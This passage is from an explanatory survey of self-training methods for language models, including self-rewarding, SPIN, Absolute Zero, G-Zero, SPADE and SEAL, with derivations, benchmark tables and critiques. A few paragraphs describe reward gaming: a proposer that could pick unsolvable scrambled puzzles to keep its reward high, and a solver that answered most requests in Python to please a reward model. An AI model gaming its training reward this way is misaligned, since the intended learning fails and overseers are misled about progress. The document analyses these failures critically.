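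The researchers in this experiment used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to evaluate 2,000 candidate judging examples and kept the 1,871 on which its ranking matched the existing ratings. Yuan and colleagues had used human rankings and evaluations by a version of the model itself for this step. The later method therefore fits the no-teacher sense of "self" less well, although its name still contains "self-rewarding".

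### Training a judge without using its own scores

By 2026, researchers were still trying to benefit from a changing judge without training it on its own mistakes. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that using pairs of responses chosen by a judge risks reinforcing its biases. They instead use pairs ranked by how the responses were produced.

J-Zero has a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger and the Solver start as copies of one base model. A script trains the Judge on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the Challenger and the Solver both answer a task the Challenger wrote, and the script marks the Solver's answer as better because only the Solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the second, the Challenger breaks a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the script marks the combined answer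 as better than the one the Solver gives in a single attempt.

These assumptions aren't always true. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the training loop, compare the responses. It picked the Solver's response over the Challenger's in 87.9% of cases in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It picked the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases at first, but in more than half from the fourth round on. The Solver presumably had to become good enough at the parts before combining them produced a better answer.

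The approach worked better than keeping the Judge frozen. With Qwen3-4B-Base as both Challenger and Solver, the two versions improved at a similar rate for about three rounds. The version with the frozen Judge then levelled off at an average benchmark score of 34.5, while the full version kept improving through ten rounds and reached 37.6. This supports the original argument that a fixed judge eventually limits a model's improvement.

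J-Zero doesn't support using the same model to answer and score, however, because its Judge began as a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, separate from the other two models. Chu and colleagues suggest a single model could one day fill all three roles, but they leave open how to train it.

### A proof about a different reward

With so many ways for self-rewarding to fail, a proof that it works would be valuable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, claim the first rigorous guarantees for the method. Their model doesn't score responses with a rubric. The reward for a response is simply the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

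reward = log pₜ(y|x)

The reward is therefore highest for whatever the model was already most likely to write. Suppose each round fully optimizes this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from that round's starting model. Each probability p then becomes proportional to p^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. Like majority voting, this makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

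Fu and colleagues measure how spread out a model's answers are by its "policy condition number", κ. For each prompt, they take 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, and κ is the average over all prompts. If the most likely response always has probability 0.01, κ is 100. Long responses make κ very large. If the most likely response always has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, κ is about 38,000.

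Their first result is a lower bound for a single round of training on n examples. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its favourite response a probability of 50% or less is at least on the order of √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model. The full formula also includes the number of possible models that training chooses among. A model whose probability is spread over many answers therefore can't reliably concentrate it on one answer in a single round without a great deal of data.

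The second result covers T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite response has a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

1/(γ·δ·√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ]

In this formula, c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ measures the smallest gap between that response and the second most likely one. Using four times as many examples per round halves the factor in front of the brackets. The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds increases. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding succeeds because it overcomes a poor starting model.

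The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that extra rounds can at most halve the bound. By definition, c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays. A starting model that is very unsure on even one prompt also makes c small, which keeps the term that stays large however many rounds follow.

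The guarantee also covers only how decisive the model is, not how good its answers are. A model "fails" when it gives too little probability to its own most probable answer, so one that wrongly gives 99% probability to Sydney being the capital of Australia counts as a success. The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They defend the reward by pointing to experiments in which it did surprisingly well on reasoning tasks. That is plausible where a model's most probable answers tend to be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The proofs apply to an idealized training procedure and a simple class of models, and the researchers leave full Transformers, the type of network that language models use, to future work.

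"Self-reward" thus refers to at least three different quantities, which can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose training leaves response A's probability at 0.02 and raises response B's from 0.0001 to 0.001. The reward that Fu and colleagues analyse is higher for A (−3.9, against −6.9 for B), while the reward in the CREAM experiments is higher for B (2.3, against 0 for A). A model judging by Yuan and colleagues' rubric could score either response higher, because its scores depend on what the responses say.

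## SPIN: playing against the previous version

Self-rewarding can reinforce a model's mistakes because nothing outside the model checks whether an answer is good. In a game, the rules determine who won, and programs for checkers, backgammon and Go became strong by playing against themselves. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies self-play to language models. Its method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), trains a model to distinguish the responses in a dataset from those written by its own previous checkpoint, and the model thereby learns to write more like the dataset.

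### Self-play in games

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel programmed an IBM computer to play checkers. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. It learned the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed after each move, while Beta's stayed fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta got a copy of Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks usually triggered a drastic change to Alpha's weights. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote it.

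Samuel wrote the list of 38 features himself. He also built in the fixed assumption that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if this assumption were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and practice would only make it better at giving pieces away.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, needed less help. A neural network chooses the moves for both sides and estimates each side's chances of winning. After every move, training shifts the earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The network starts with random weights, so its first games can last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reports that after 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as his earlier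 program, which had learned from recorded expert games. With some hand-designed features added, TD-Gammon nearly equalled the best human players. In the title of an earlier Tesauro paper, *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, "self-teaching" plainly means learning without a teacher.

Go followed in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and practised only against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by learning from thousands of human games. According to its developer, DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

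These programs can do without human examples because the rules define a good move as one that helps to win. People set that standard when they wrote the rules, but a short piece of code can determine who won any finished game, even one between players far better than the programmer. A move that no expert would choose still counts as good if it helps to win. A DeepMind blog post quoted in Scientific American describes AlphaGo Zero's technique as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

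Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, which he said was not true of many problems of economic importance. Most requests to an assistant don't have definite, known rules either.

### What SPIN does in each round

SPIN replaces the rules with an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of prompts and good responses. Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the base model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection. They took the opening prompt and response from 50,000 of these conversations.

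In each round, the current checkpoint answers all the prompts. A script pairs each answer with the dataset's response and always marks the dataset's response as better. Training on these pairs produces the checkpoint for the next round.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model answered that 55% use cars, 23% public transport, 12% bikes and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. The response in the dataset begins "I don't have access to current data" and then says buses have historically been the most popular. After one round of SPIN, the model also began by saying it lacked the latest statistics, and it described the city's transport without giving percentages.

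In SPIN, then, the model supplies the examples of what to avoid, whereas in STaR it supplies the ones to imitate.

### From two players to one loss

Chen and colleagues derive their training objective from a game between two players. The "opponent" tries to generate responses that look like those in the dataset, and the "main player" tries to tell the two apart.

The main player is a function f that should give a high value to responses from the dataset and a low value to responses from the previous checkpoint. Write x for the prompt, w for the dataset's response and l for the checkpoint's. The simplest aim would be to make the gap f(x,w) − f(x,l) as large as possible, but training could then increase the gap forever. The researchers instead use the logistic loss, which flattens out as the gap grows:

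loss = log( 1 + e^−[ f(x,w) − f(x,l) ] ) = −log σ( f(x,w) − f(x,l) )

The opponent's aim is to generate responses that f values highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous checkpoint. If pₜ gives the previous checkpoint's probabilities, the best possible opponent gives each response y a probability proportional to

pₜ(y|x) · e^( f(x,y) / β )

The next step is to require that this ideal opponent is itself a language model with probabilities p. Solving for f gives

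f(x,y) = β · log( p(y|x) / pₜ(y|x) )

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out in the gap. The main player therefore doesn't need a network of its own, because comparing the new model's probabilities with the old model's gives f. Putting this into the logistic loss gives the final form:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w|x) / pₜ(w|x) ) − log( p(l|x) / pₜ(l|x) ) ] )

This is the DPO loss, with the previous checkpoint as the frozen copy. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods "fundamentally different". DPO starts from a model of how people choose between two responses and needs a set of such choices, while SPIN needs only fine-tuning data. SPIN also repeats the process with new answers each time, and its theory allows other loss functions. These differences are real, but with the logistic loss, the calculation for any given pair is the same.

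At the start of a round, the model in training is identical to the previous checkpoint, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), which is log 2 or about 0.693. If training then makes the dataset's response 20 times as probable and leaves the probability of the checkpoint's answer unchanged, the expression in brackets becomes log 20, about 3.0. With β = 0.1, the value in the first three rounds, the loss falls to −log σ(0.30), about 0.555. A response of 100 tokens becomes 20 times as probable if each token becomes only 3% more probable. If the checkpoint's answer also becomes half as probable, the loss falls to 0.526.

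The loss can also fall when both responses become less probable. If the dataset's response becomes half as probable and the checkpoint's answer one-fortieth as probable, the loss is again 0.555, even though the model is now less likely to give the response it is meant to imitate.

### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that if the previous checkpoint gives every response the same probability as the process that produced the dataset, no change to the model can lower the expected loss. In that case w and l come from the same distribution, so any two responses are equally likely to appear in either order. A model that prefers one of them by the margin in the example above has a loss of 0.555 when that response is w and 0.854 when it is l. The average is 0.704, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by preferring neither. If the checkpoint's probabilities differ from those of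 the process that produced the dataset, then for a suitable β some other model has a lower expected loss.

The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters can match the data exactly. It also identifies where training would stop, without establishing that training gets there. A second theorem gives the result of one fully optimized round, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to

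pₜ(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / pₜ(y|x) )^(1/β)

where p_data is the response's probability in the dataset. Suppose that the dataset favours one of two answers by 60% to 40% and the model gives each 50%. With β = 2, the model's probability for the favoured answer goes to 55% after one round and continues towards 60%. With β = 1, it reaches 60% at once. With β = 0.1, it overshoots to 98%, and the next round takes it to almost 0%. Chen and colleagues say this theorem confirms that SPIN naturally converges, but by their formula the rounds converge only if β is above 0.5. Their own training at 0.1 presumably avoided these swings because it stopped far short of the full optimum in each round.

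More importantly, SPIN trains the model to match the dataset, so the dataset limits how good the model can become. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit as a "ceiling". If the model had learned the correct commuting figures for Southampton and gave them, the script would still mark its answer as worse than the dataset's vague one, and training would make the correct answer less probable. In Go, by contrast, a player that finds a better move than any in the human record wins more games.

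A fixed target also has an advantage over self-rewarding, because the model's errors can't affect which response counts as better.

### Results in 2024

The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged accuracy on six tests, including GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives a model's answers in short conversations a score out of 10.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench |
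|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-sft-full | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 63.16 | not given |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 61.31 | not given |

All four rounds used the same 50,000 prompts. From the second round on, the researchers also kept the previous round's pairs, so each of those rounds used 100,000 pairs. The DPO model in the last row started from the same checkpoint and learned from about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had evaluated. SPIN overtook it in the second round without any new judgments.

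Fine-tuning zephyr-7b-sft-full on the conversations once more in the ordinary way lowered its leaderboard average to 57.23, so the gain didn't come simply from more training on the same responses. The model evidently learned something from the contrast with its own answers that it could no longer learn from imitation alone.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of its earlier value in the third round and raised β from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth. Both changes make the model move less from its previous version, so they could explain some of the slowdown.

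### Who wrote the "human" responses

Chen and colleagues describe the main player as telling the model's responses from those of humans, and they present SPIN as a way to get more out of human-annotated data. In their experiments, however, the responses treated as human were written by ChatGPT and came from the UltraChat dataset. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, describe building UltraChat by having one copy of ChatGPT play the user while another wrote the replies. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions, after generating 30 broad topics for them. The researchers designed the procedure and the prompts, and some conversations start from passages of web text, but no person wrote the replies.

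The SPIN paper mentions in its experimental setup that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models. The replies also read like a chatbot's. One about commuting in Southampton includes the sentence "I don't have access to current data," and another about the economy of Horsham opens with a similar disclaimer.

In these experiments, SPIN therefore isn't "self" in the sense of having no teacher. ChatGPT, a stronger model that OpenAI had already aligned, wrote every response that the model learned to prefer. The model had also learned from ChatGPT's replies before SPIN began. Chen and colleagues write that SPIN needs no expert annotator, whether a person or a more advanced model such as GPT-4. This is true of judging the responses, since a script always marks the dataset's response as better, but an expert model wrote the dataset's responses. The model could at best reach ChatGPT's 2023 standard,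 so the results can't show whether SPIN brings a model up to a human standard.

SPIN can't satisfy both the no-teacher-model and no-human-labels senses of "self", because a person or another model has to supply the target responses. With a dataset written by people, it would have no teacher model but would depend on human labels. The experiments used ChatGPT's replies instead, so strictly speaking they satisfy the no-human-labels sense, since no person wrote or graded the examples. Sun and colleagues, however, would count those replies as annotations.

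The data-source sense fits half of each pair. The model writes the rejected response, and everything it learns to imitate comes from elsewhere.

### A game or a supply of bad examples

Chen and colleagues have a reasonable case for calling SPIN a game. It has two roles with different aims, and the same model takes both, if successive checkpoints count as the same model. The opponent also improves. As the model's answers get closer to the dataset's, the main player finds it harder to tell them apart. The researchers compare this with generative adversarial networks, which use two separate networks, one that produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another that learns to detect them.

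Updating the opponent also improved results in the SPIN experiments. Longer training on the first round's answers soon stopped helping and never reached the score that the second round achieved with answers from the new opponent.

Samuel's checkers program is a good comparison because its learning player, Alpha, also trained against a fixed opponent, Beta. Beta received Alpha's scoring system only if Alpha won. In SPIN, the new checkpoint becomes the opponent at the end of every round without having to beat anyone. Within a round, training always ranks the opponent's answer below the dataset's response, even when the answer is good. The two players aren't really opposed either, since a single change to the parameters serves both of them, which is why the derivation ends in a single loss function.

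"Self-play" in SPIN therefore mainly refers to making negative examples that improve as the model does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to see it similarly. *SPADE*, their paper on a system that invents its own training tasks, includes what is apparently the SPIN paper among early self-play methods for language models, but describes its use of seed data as "self-distillation", alongside self-rewarding.

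The method in *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fits the name better. One copy of a base model, the generator, learns to write claims that a given document doesn't support, and another copy, the detector, learns to catch them. The researchers freeze each in turn while they train the other. The detector checks each false claim ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of checks that miss the claim, or zero if all ten miss it. The players' interests do conflict here, because the generator earns a high reward only for claims that the detector mostly gets wrong.

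Setting the generator against the detector created a problem that the game of checkers doesn't have. The generator could earn a high reward by writing a true claim, because the detector would correctly accept it and the script would count that as a failure to catch an unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues had to add a check that the claim was unsupported. The generator earned a reward only if its claim left out the known correct answer, taken from an existing set of questions and answers, or mentioned a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document.

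## Self-play without human-written training examples

SPIN needs a good response to every prompt, and Hallucination Self-Play needs questions with known answers. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that need neither, because a model both invents and solves the tasks. They call their methods "zero data" or "data-free". If "self" can mean that people neither write nor grade the training examples, the word should fit these systems best.

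### Absolute Zero: puzzles that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Ordinary software, called a Python executor, then runs the program to compute the output. For example, if the program reverses a list and doubles every number in it, and the input is [1, 2, 3], the executor returns [6, 4, 2].

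Each puzzle hides a program, its input or its output. In deduction, the model predicts the output from the program and the input. In abduction, it tries to find an input that makes the program produce a given output. In induction, it writes the program from inputs and their outputs. Before proposing a new puzzle, the model receives a few of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

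The executor throws out programs that crash and determines whether an answer is right. This makes it much safer than a majority vote, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets no reward.

As solver, the model receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. To reward the proposer, the script has the model attempt each new puzzle several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

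reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A puzzle that the model always or never solves teaches it little, so it earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula favours harder ones. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the model solves four times earns 0.5, while one that it solves only once earns 0.875. The reward in Test-Time Self-Play, the system of Yoshiyama and colleagues, does peak in the middle:

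reward = 1 − 2·|s − ½|

Here four successes out of eight attempts earn 1, and a single success earns 0.25. Yoshiyama and colleagues chose this formula because training compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which gives the strongest signal when the two are equally common. Both formulas use the success rate as a proxy for whether a task will improve the model.

The puzzles involve only code, but training on them also improved the models' performance in mathematics. Average accuracy on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for its code-specialised version. Across coding and mathematics, Zhao and colleagues report an average score 1.8 points above that of earlier models trained from a base model on human-curated problems, in some cases tens of thousands of them. Larger models gained more, with the coding models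 improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The 7-billion-parameter coding model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding skill increases the gains from this kind of training. If so, the results depend partly on the code the model had already learned from, and people presumably wrote most of that code.

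### Verdicts without an executor

A Python executor can't check an essay or a travel plan. R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses no executor and instead treats the solver's majority answer as correct. According to Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, R-Zero trains two separate models that start from the same base. Finding the majority requires answers that a script can compare, so R-Zero suits mathematics better than conversation.

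R-Zero's effect on other abilities is uncertain. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Zero. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but its strictest score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. Chu and colleagues also tested R-Zero on the same model and saw the same IFEval score rise from 46.4% to 50.5%. The two groups' baseline scores differed, so their test procedures evidently did too, and Chu and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint.

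*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to open-ended requests. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acts as both the Challenger, which writes requests, and the Solver, which responds to them. It acts as the Challenger only when given a special prompt. A separate reward model scores several responses to each request. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score, so it is highest for requests that the Solver handles badly.

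Some of these games degenerated, and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score to both players' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model grades each exchange out of seven, using a rubric the researchers wrote that gives points for both a clear request and a helpful answer. Even so, harder requests weren't always better. In one request after 1,000 iterations, the Challenger asked the Solver to build a working submarine that runs on a 12-litre scuba tank, although the Challenger's prompt forbids requests that a language model can't carry out.

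GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on the AlpacaEval prompts. Against itself, the original model would win about a third of comparisons and tie another third. The trained model won 40.6%, or 40.1% without the second score. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca's data won 40.9%. Self-play thus nearly matched training on a ready-made dataset, though that dataset also came from a language model, text-davinci-003.

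Nobody grades examples during this training, but human judgments still enter through the reward model, as in the second stage of RLHF. Language Self-Play's reward model belongs to the Skywork series, whose developers used both people and AI models to curate its preference data. J-Zero's Judge started from a model in the same series. "Self" in the sense of "without human labels" therefore doesn't fully fit either method.

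### G-Zero and SPADE: hints in place of a judge

Huang and colleagues designed G-Zero to avoid judges altogether. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. A script marks the hinted answer as better, much as SPIN's script always marks the dataset's response as better. The Generator then trains on the pair with a form of DPO.

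The Proposer's reward depends on how much less probable the hint makes the Generator's unaided answer. For a question q, a hint h and an answer with the tokens a₁ to a_T,

δ = (1/T) · Σₜ [ log p(aₜ | q, earlier tokens) − log p(aₜ | q, h, earlier tokens) ]

A hint that adds nothing new leaves δ near 0. In the first round, the pairs kept for training had an average δ of about 0.05, so the hint made a typical token roughly 5% less probable. The Proposer also loses reward for long hints and repeated questions.

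A misleading hint can also raise δ by making a good answer less probable. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because they suspect that those hints give away the solution. They also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, but the guarantee weakens as the number of wrongly ordered pairs grows. After two rounds, the average of seven scores had risen modestly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

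In SPADE, the model first acts as designer, writing a Python program that contains a complete game or a simulated set of office tools, including the code that decides what earns a reward. A word-guessing game, for instance, would store the secret word, give feedback on each guess and give a reward of 1 for the right answer. The same model then plays the game.

The designer also writes a hint. To measure how much it helps, Liu and colleagues have the model play with and without it and take the difference between the average scores. A large difference indicates that the game is solvable but that the model can't yet solve it alone. This difference makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours games that the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

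With a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, SPADE raised the average on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for training on a fixed set of 400 human-engineered environments. SPADE's model supplies the tasks, the responses and part of the standard for judging them, because its code defines what counts as winning each game. The researchers still decide which games are worth rewarding. They also give the designer human-written documents to draw on, so SPADE isn't a zero-data system.

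| System | Task writer and solver | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | one model | Python executor |
| R-Zero | two models from one base | the solver's majority answer |
| Language Self-Play | one model with two prompts | a reward model, plus a frozen copy of the starting model |
| G-Zero | two models | a rule that the hinted answer is better |
| SPADE | one model | code that the model writes for each game |
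| J-Zero | two models from one base | a third model, which trains alongside them |

"Self-play" evidently doesn't require the players to share parameters. Yoshiyama and colleagues gave the proposer and the solver separate adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to one frozen model, because training a single adapter for both roles produced conflicting updates.

### What "zero data" leaves in place

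In the systems so far, "zero data" refers only to the final stage of training. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and could hardly have written a Python puzzle or a request for travel advice without it. Language Self-Play even starts from a model that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

The prompts also reflect human choices. G-Zero's Proposer receives a list of things a user might ask for, such as emails, poems and career advice, with an instruction to limit mathematics and logic to about one request in six. In the first round, requests for advice made up 30% of the training pairs. A list like this serves some of the same purpose as Self-Instruct's seed tasks, since it shows the model what kinds of exercise the researchers want.

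The executor is another human contribution. Python's designers decided what every valid program does, just as people wrote the rules of Go. Python's rules can determine the answer to a puzzle that no person has seen, but not which puzzles are worth learning from.

Finally, researchers use benchmarks to control training. Chu and colleagues stopped training with each method when its average score on one group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the checkpoint from just before the decline. Human-written test questions therefore helped determine which model they reported, even though no model was trained on those questions. This also inflates the results slightly, because they used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it.

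### How long the loops keep improving

AlphaGo Zero went on improving through millions of games against itself, and the developers of these systems hope for something similar. Kuba and colleagues write that their training could run "effectively, indefinitely". Comparisons from 2026 are less encouraging. When Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three of the methods, R-Zero and G-Zero reached their best scores in the second round and then declined, while J-Zero was still improving in the tenth. The table gives each method's average at its best checkpoint:

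| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero had an advantage in this comparison because only its Judge began with knowledge of human preferences. Each of the ten rounds trains the Solver for just 15 steps, or 150 steps in total.

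Such loops stall partly because of repetition. Liu and colleagues ran SPADE without its 15,000 mathematics and science documents. By the Vendi score, a standard measure of diversity, about 68 in every 100 games were effectively distinct with the documents, compared with 4 without them. At one point, the model wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The version without documents peaked at an average of 53.5 around step 100 of 400 and then got worse, while full SPADE stayed strong until late in the run.

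Varied games alone did not improve the model either. Liu and colleagues tried a version that kept the documents but did not train the designer or show it earlier games. Its games were as varied as those of the full SPADE method, but the model's average fell to 40.5, almost ten points lower than before training.

Even strong models write repetitive requests when given no examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each this way. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. DeepSeek-V4's requests scored about 12 and GPT-5.5's about 11, compared with 20 for the 175 seed tasks that people wrote for Self-Instruct. When the researchers drew on the whole seed set in their prompts, the score for the generated requests rose to 29. A small amount of human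 writing can therefore add a lot of variety, which is an argument against insisting on no human-written data.

Yu and colleagues also report that gains from self-training on mathematics faded after three rounds. By then, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or made the models worse. They attribute this to errors accumulating in the models' own labels. Those runs began with some labelled data, so starting with human answers doesn't prevent gains from stalling.

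The proposer's reward is another problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a proposer may find a question whose success rate stays at the most rewarding level whatever the solver learns. For example, a puzzle might ask for the last digit of a number that a program has thoroughly scrambled. If the solver can't reverse the scrambling, it will guess right about a tenth of the time, however long it trains. Under Absolute Zero's formula, the proposer would often receive a reward of about 0.9 for such puzzles, and the solver would learn nothing from them. The same paper describes a "tunnel-vision" proposer, which never moves on from a specific task. Learning eventually stops because the solver can't improve at that task forever.

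This differs from Go, where the aim is to exploit the rules as fully as possible. In task-inventing loops, optimizing the proposer's reward too much can defeat the purpose of training. The paper also argues that such a loop would probably not preserve good human language, because nothing keeps the players writing as people do if another code works better.

A model's starting ability also limits what it can gain from self-play. Yoshiyama and colleagues found that practice problems a model generated itself helped it with hard programming problems it could already sometimes solve, but not with those it almost never solved.

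### Starting from random parameters

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also removed the earlier training on human text. They begin with two small networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time, the way a base model predicts text.

The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shorthand ones, and every string of them runs without an error. One program that the generator found is essentially this:

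+[.++]

The first plus sign adds 1 to a memory cell. The brackets form a loop, in which the full stop outputs the cell's value and the two plus signs add 2 to it. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and there is nothing in them to learn, so this reward has the same weakness as the scrambled-number puzzle. They chose a different one after trying several on a small scale. Leaving out a scaling factor for each parameter, it is

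reward = | g · (θ_half − θ_now) |

θ_now stands for the learner's current parameters and θ_half for those it had halfway back through training. The gradient g describes how the learner's error on the new output changes with each parameter, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the learner had only two parameters, which differ from their halfway values by 0.3 and 0.1. A program with the gradient (2, 1) gets a reward of 0.7. If the learner has already mastered the output, the gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. A program with the gradient (1, −3) also gets a reward of 0, because it would push the learner in a direction unrelated to what it has been learning.

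The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which either network had trained on. Its prediction error fell predictably as they spent more computation on self-play, following

error = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the error that no amount of it removes, and A and α are constants. For most kinds of data, α was comparable to its value for models trained directly on that kind, with DNA as the exception. That result concerns how fast the error falls. The error that remains at the end is larger, because self-play can teach general patterns such as copying and nesting but not facts. No program on a blank machine would tell the learner that "chien" is French for "dog".

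Programs drawn at random produced much slower progress than those from the trained generator. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up some new tasks from examples in its input. Given enough examples, it reversed strings with almost perfect accuracy.

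The experiment is small, with networks of fewer than 25 million parameters. GPT-3 is at least 7,000 times as large. Human data also influenced the training indirectly, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the learner's error on web text and DNA. They acknowledge this as a limited leak.

Even so, the no-human-labels sense of "self" fits this system better than it fits any of the others. People wrote none of the data that either network trained on, and neither network started from a model trained on human writing. But the data-source sense fits only the generator, which trains partly on its own programs. The learner, which is the model the researchers test, trains entirely on another network's output. In Absolute Zero, one model writes the puzzles it learns from, but it could do so only after learning from human text and code.

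## SEAL: a model that writes its own training updates

In the self-play systems, a model may invent every exercise, but the researchers decide how it trains on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, give the model some influence over that too. In their method, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", a text that determines its next round of fine-tuning. In one of their two experiments, the self-edit is material to train on. In the other, it is a list of settings, such as the number of passes through the training data.

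The SEAL paper compares the first kind of self-edit to a student's notes. Students preparing for an exam often rewrite the lectures in their own words, which tends to help them more than the original wording. By contrast, a language model normally trains on a document as it stands.

### One passage through both loops

SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on a self-edit, and the outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The first experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with human-written questions and answers about them. The goal is for the model to answer the questions later without seeing the passage.

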